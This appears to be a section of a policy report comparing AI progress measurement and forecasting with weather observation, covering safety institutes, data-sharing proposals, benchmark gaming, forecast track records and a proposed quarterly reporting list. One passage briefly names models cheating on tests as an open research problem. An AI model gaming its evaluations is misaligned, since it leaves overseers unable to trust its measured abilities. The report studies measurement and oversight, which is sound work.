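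The UN General Assembly created a similar body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary of existing research. They include experts from China and the United States, which gives the panel a wider reach than the network of institutes. However, it has access only to the models and company data that others choose to provide.

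The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They rate AI in nine areas, such as language, problem solving, vision and social interaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human ability. Experts judged the systems of late 2024 to be at level 2 or 3 in every area. The indicators are broader than most benchmarks and easier for a minister to understand. But the scale has only five levels, so a model can improve a great deal without changing level, and a forecaster can't fit a trend to the ratings.

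Like the panels, ECMWF relies on measurements made by others, including weather balloon readings, so this reliance isn't a weakness in itself. But ECMWF gets hundreds of millions of observations a day under common standards, and within two weeks it can check every forecast against what happened. The panels get whatever researchers and companies have published, in units that don't match, and write a judgement that often can't be scored. The evidence can be months old by the time the judgement is published.

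| | Who measures | Who must share | Who pays | Who processes | Who publishes scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Weather Watch | National weather services and satellite agencies | All WMO members, for core data | Each country, for its own instruments | World, regional and national centres | Forecasting centres, by WMO's method |
| ECMWF | The same services and agencies | The same WMO members | Member states, the EU and customers | ECMWF | ECMWF, for itself and other centres |
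| UK institute | Its own staff | Nobody | UK government | Its own staff | The institute, often without naming models |
| US centre | Its own staff and other agencies | Nobody | US government | Its own staff | The centre, for a few models |
| International network | Member institutes | Nobody | Members | Members that lead each exercise | The network, after each exercise |
| International AI Safety Report | Outside researchers, institutes and companies | Nobody | Mainly the UK government | The experts who write it | It has no scores of its own |
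| UN panel | Outside researchers, institutes and companies | Nobody | The UN | 40 experts | It has no scores of its own |
| OECD indicators | Outside researchers | Nobody | The OECD | OECD staff and experts | The OECD, as levels from 1 to 5 |

### Money, legal power and method

Weather and AI differ most in the third column. A weather service can measure the air over its own territory without asking anybody, and WMO rules then oblige it to share core data. The British institute can't measure an unreleased model in California without the developer's agreement, which the developer has no obligation to give. The EU is the clearest exception among the network's members, though its new powers to evaluate models are less certain for models that aren't yet on the market.

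More money wouldn't change this, but it could pay for other things forecasters lack, such as long tasks with reliable human completion times. At METR's minimum rate, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, so three attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $2.4 million. That is about a quarter of the US centre's yearly budget and 3% of the British institute's. Money would also pay for better scaffolds, more repeated runs and human graders in more languages.

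Legal power matters most for information that only companies have, including how good their internal models are and how much AI speeds up their research. It would also affect what the institutes publish, because an institute that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to embarrass it. That may or may not be why AISI leaves models unnamed. A national law would have limits. If Britain made access a condition of selling a model there, a developer could keep its newest models out of the country.

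More research is needed on how to stop models from cheating on tests, how to estimate what share of the cheating testers miss, and how to use scores on short, checkable tasks to predict performance on work that needs judgement. Neither a bigger budget nor a new law would solve these problems by itself. The institutes are working on some of them. AISI describes three articles by network members on open questions. In one, Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about how a test works while withholding dangerous details and questions that could leak into training data.

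## Arguments for and against a weather-style system for AI

Trackers, companies and safety institutes all measure some part of AI progress, but nobody collects the same figures from every leading developer. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several ways to change this. Most objections are based on a difference between AI and the weather, and the replies vary in quality.

### What the proposals would collect

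In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments should measure AI themselves, as they already measure inflation and road traffic. They wanted governments to test AI products for harms, such as facial recognition that works worse for some groups, and to follow research through publications, benchmarks and the computing power that experiments need. Governments would also track who controls the chips, data and skilled people. Officials would choose what to measure and keep the main databases, but could pay universities or companies to do some of the work.

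The two worried that a new measurement body might produce results no policymaker needed. They therefore suggested starting with small pilot projects, each for a particular client in government. One might track which jobs companies use AI for, and another might run a competition to find flaws in widely used vision systems.

Whittlestone and Clark asked little of the companies. Under their proposal, governments would test what any customer could buy without seeking privileged access to internal information, although companies might privately warn them about security threats. This would leave out unreleased models and the effect of AI on the companies' own research. Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would pay for measurement that suited their commercial interests. OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark partly fits that prediction, though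 Epoch AI runs the benchmark.

In *Information Markets and AI Development*, Clark (2023) developed the idea into "technical observatories", which would monitor AI publications and feed the results into policymaking. This would miss any research that companies don't publish.

Forecasters have asked for shared data on AI. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) listed data series that somebody should collect systematically, including the price of computation, the size of models, and the number of organizations that have trained a model within a factor of 10 or 100 of the largest. He also wanted surveys of AI researchers to run on a fixed schedule, with forecasting questions about their results written five years ahead.

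*We need Git for AI Timelines*, a post from 2026, proposes a shared repository of forecasts. Each forecaster would keep a file with probabilities for an agreed milestone and record a reason for every change, as programmers do when they change code. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updates its predictions about once a quarter. One of its members replied to the post that more frequent updates were possible but might become a burden.

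The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, made the proposal that comes closest to the companies' own data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proposes that frontier developers measure, in a standard format, how much of their research AI does. They would share the results with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a "trusted consortium".

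Plans for a pooled research centre are more ambitious and have a different purpose. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI. He also proposes national regulation, an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, and an agreement on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that international proposals of this kind depend on chip-monitoring methods that aren't yet good enough. Belfield also cites a 2024 Euractiv report that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had backed a €100 billion "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European countries run together near Geneva.

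These centres would build AI, whereas ECMWF does not create the weather it forecasts. Their staff would know how fast their own models were improving but would still need figures from every other developer to forecast progress across the field. A closer equivalent of ECMWF would be a pooled forecasting centre that received data from all the companies, which RAND's consortium could provide. Copying an existing institution may be a mistake in any case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that many researchers reject that approach and that several proposals combine functions from different bodies.

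### Why rivals would tell each other anything

A weather service loses almost nothing when another country uses its temperature readings, but a frontier AI developer that reveals how fast its research is going may lose as much as its rivals gain. Suppose each of two companies would gain $10 million from learning the other's progress and lose $12 million from revealing its own. An exchange would leave both $2 million worse off. Governments and forecasters might gain far more than the companies would lose, but they aren't part of the exchange.

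Sarma and colleagues call this a collective action problem. They add that a company may fear regulation or bad publicity if it is the only one to report that AI is doing much of its research.

Rivals agreed to share weather data during the Cold War and in the 1995 compromise over data sales, but neither agreement required them to give up much. These precedents support asking AI companies for a short list of figures, not for their research records.

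A consortium could limit what companies reveal to rivals by publishing only totals. If three companies use 100, 200 and 300 units of computing power for research, the consortium would publish 600. The first company could subtract its own 100 and learn that the other two use 500 together, but not how much each uses. If there were only two companies, each could work out the other's figure this way. Totals therefore give companies little protection in an industry with so few leaders.

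A law requiring disclosure would do more, because a company loses less by disclosing when its rivals have to disclose too. OpenAI's call in September 2026 for compulsory public tracking suggests that at least one leading company could accept such a law.

### Races and dangerous findings

Publishing data about AI progress could do harm. Technical details could help other developers go faster, which was Anthropic's reason for its redactions. Even a figure without those details could intensify a race, since a company that learns it is behind may cut back on safety work to catch up.

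A bare figure could have the opposite effect, though. A company that wrongly believes its rivals are ahead might slow down if it saw the real numbers. Evidence of fast progress can also strengthen the case for caution. After METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called for the industry to pause or slow frontier AI development. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

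Companies could reduce both risks by reporting in confidence or after a delay. Meteorologists learned a great deal from military weather records that reached them decades late, but AI forecasters can't wait that long. If companies report every quarter and the public sees the figures three months after the quarter ends, the latest public figure will be between three and six months old. That would be acceptable for checking a trend but too slow for a government that needs to respond to a sudden jump, so officials could see the figures immediately and the public later.

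Some details, such as a new training method or a way to make a weapon, would still be dangerous after any reasonable delay. Safety institutes face the same problem when they share information with one another. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) weighs the benefits and risks of passing the British and American institutes' information to their international network. Because outsiders couldn't check an evaluator's work, a second evaluator should be able to.

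### Companies can train towards the test

A benchmark score can rise because a company has made that score a goal, whereas measuring air pressure doesn't change it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Anthropic often puts it first when announcing a model, and some people's job is to raise scores on it.

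If a figure triggers regulation, companies have the opposite incentive. A company that has to take expensive precautions once AI doubles the speed of its research has a reason to report a figure just under the threshold, such as 1.9. Some forecasters expected a similar effect on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, because a high score might attract scrutiny. But the top published score reached 82% by the end of 2025, well above the median forecast of 62%, so fear of scrutiny evidently didn't prevent the publication of high scores.

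Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that change every month, tests computer-generated at the moment of use, and secret test sets under strict access controls. An independent body could also keep equally difficult public and secret versions of the same test. If a model scored 90% on the public version and 70% on the secret one, the 20-point gap would be a rough estimate of how much its training had inflated the public score.

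Some quantities are harder to manipulate than benchmark scores. A company can't easily hide the cooling equipment on a large data centre, and customers' payments show up in its accounts. But these quantities measure what goes into AI and how much people buy, so they can't replace tests of what it can do.

Forecasts about AI can also affect the outcome, as Sempere points out, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change a storm's course. If a forecast of serious danger leads a government to take precautions, the danger may pass and the forecast may look wrong.

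### Few forecasts and slow answers

ECMWF can check a five-day forecast after five days and another one the next day. Forecasts of AI take much longer to check. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) looked at 111 questions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had a clear answer by June 2023.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Participants' accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship with their views about catastrophic risks by 2100. A good short-term record is therefore little help in deciding whose long-term forecast to believe.

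Forecasts of rare events are especially hard to evaluate. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. The probability that it doesn't happen in ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. In that case, a forecaster who said 0% every year would score better than one who correctly said 2%.

Regular reporting would help with short-term forecasts, because forecasters could check their predictions against each new figure. If companies reported ten quantities every quarter, 40 forecasts could be checked each year. These wouldn't be 40 independent tests, because in a year of unusually fast progress most forecasts would miss in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its expert panel, LEAP, new questions every month, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It first repeated a question in the panel's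 eighth round, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Researchers need repeated questions to see whether people's views change as new data come in.

### Data without a trusted model

AI forecasters have no equivalent of the physical equations behind weather models, so they mostly extend past trends. Better data help them measure a trend more exactly but don't show when it will change. Sempere suspects that the right explanation is often missing from the ones AI forecasters consider. His example is the rise of large language models, which few people who worried about AI had prepared for.

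Old weather data became more useful once models improved, as the reruns of 1950s observations showed. That is a reason to start keeping good records of AI now, but AI records may never gain value in the same way. Physicists knew the basic equations of the atmosphere before computers could solve them, while nobody knows whether comparable laws govern AI progress. Still, keeping records takes few resources, and some records are impossible to make later, such as test results for an internal model that a company has since deleted.

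The AI Futures Project has built one of the more detailed models of AI progress. The model predicts, among other things, when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It originally relied on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two serious weaknesses of this method. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upwards, which can change the predicted date enormously.

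In August 2026 the group therefore added two other inputs, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. It extrapolates only the part of the speed-up factor above 1, because a factor of 1 means AI makes no difference. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will be three times as fast after a year.

Personal judgement still matters a lot in this model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to *We need Git for AI Timelines*, about half of this change came from lowering the time horizon required of an automated coder from three years to one. The stated reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

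### One estimate moves the forecast

METR's study of Anthropic had an even larger effect. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than anyone else in the group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all expected one to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They had several reasons but named METR's report as the biggest.

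Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, based on METR's estimate that the pace had doubled and on AI causing about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which is close to their figure. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's plausible range, 1.3 and 3, so the estimate behind the new dates is very uncertain.

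Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate. Those runs gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

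Using a measurement to correct an earlier forecast resembles data assimilation, but a weather centre that received such an improbable reading would compare it with readings from nearby instruments. The closest comparison here is Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up in its own research, but that report used different methods. METR's estimate could still be right, and the group could be right to change its dates. But the November update shows only that new data can change a forecast a lot. It will be much clearer by the end of 2027 whether the forecast became more accurate.

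More data doesn't always make forecasters more certain. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the range of possible dates, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but could easily widen the range instead. If progress turned out slower than expected, the remaining probability would spread over more years.

### What the scored forecasts show

Several groups have compared earlier forecasts with what happened. The AI Digest surveyed 421 people about progress in 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from LEAP, AI researchers and company leaders with events up to October 2026.

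| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Top FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Top SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
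| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 | Todd |

Most of these forecasts were too cautious. Todd found that the main exception was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. Averaging over individual predictions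 instead of categories gives 75% even without the later data. The scenario underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion annualized for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The 2025 survey offers some evidence that better data lead to better forecasts. The median forecasts were close for most benchmarks, which have published scores, but much less accurate for revenue and public concern about AI. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because the forecasters had poorer data on real-world effects.

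Old data explain only part of the error on revenue. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $14.1 billion from the old figure and $19.2 billion from the correct one. The correction closes a little under a third of the gap between the lower prediction and the actual revenue of $30.4 billion. The rest of the gap remains because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year, which few people expected.

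Todd's account of his own mistakes shows how more data can help. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old and new trends. He says he had corrected this by the end of the year and that his later forecasts were more accurate. For example, suppose an index rises by 8 points a year on the old trend and 14 on the new one, and each score is uncertain by 2 points. The trends are only 1.5 points apart after three months, which is too little to distinguish them, but 6 points apart after a year.

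The 2022 tournament is less encouraging for human judgement. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but didn't beat the trend rule. The questions covered climate and other subjects as well as AI, and many concerned things that change slowly. Even so, the results suggest that a reliable, up-to-date data series may help a forecaster more than another panel of experts.

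None of these records isolates the effect of data, because the forecasters, the questions and AI itself all changed from year to year. Following the design of an observing system experiment, researchers could give one group of forecasters the latest internal figures, withhold them from a similar group, and compare the two groups' errors a year later. They could also test a model such as the AI Futures Project's by fitting it to data up to the end of 2024 and checking its predictions for 2025.

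### A minimum list for regular reporting

The list below illustrates what a small set of compulsory figures for AI, like WMO's core data, might include. Each frontier developer would report the figures every quarter to an independent evaluator, such as a safety institute or a consortium, and the evaluator would publish some of them three months later.

| Quantity | What the public would see | What only the evaluator would see |
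|---|---|---|
| Ability of the best internal model | One combined score from an agreed set of secret tests | Score on each test, and the date staff began using the model |
| Pace of improvement | Growth in that score over the past year, compared with a fixed earlier period | Gains from better algorithms, and known bottlenecks |
| Computing power | Total for all the companies | Each company's total, split between training, experiments and customers |
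| AI's part in research | Share of a standard sample of research tasks that AI completes without help | Logs behind the figure, by type and length of task |
| Use outside the company | Revenue and number of users | Use by industry and type of work |
| The company's own forecasts | Its forecasts for the past quarter, next to the results | Its forecasts for the coming quarter |

The first two rows address the delay between internal use and release. The fourth covers what Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant early sign of a rapid jump in capability. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. A government can use this trigger only if companies agree on what counts as a research task and the sample of tasks stays the same for several years.

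The evaluator would need to keep old models available so that it could link each new test to the last, and it would need to record the software and computing budget used to produce each score.

The proposal in the last row would make forecasts easier to check. Companies know more than anyone else about their next models, and sealed forecasts would let outsiders see how well companies can predict their own progress. A company might try to look good by setting easy targets, so the evaluator should ask for a range of outcomes with probabilities and score the whole range.

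Governments could follow Whittlestone and Clark's advice and begin with a pilot that doesn't require companies' permission. They could test models already on sale, estimate computing power from satellite images and collect published revenue. They would need the companies' consent or a new law for nearly everything in the right-hand column.
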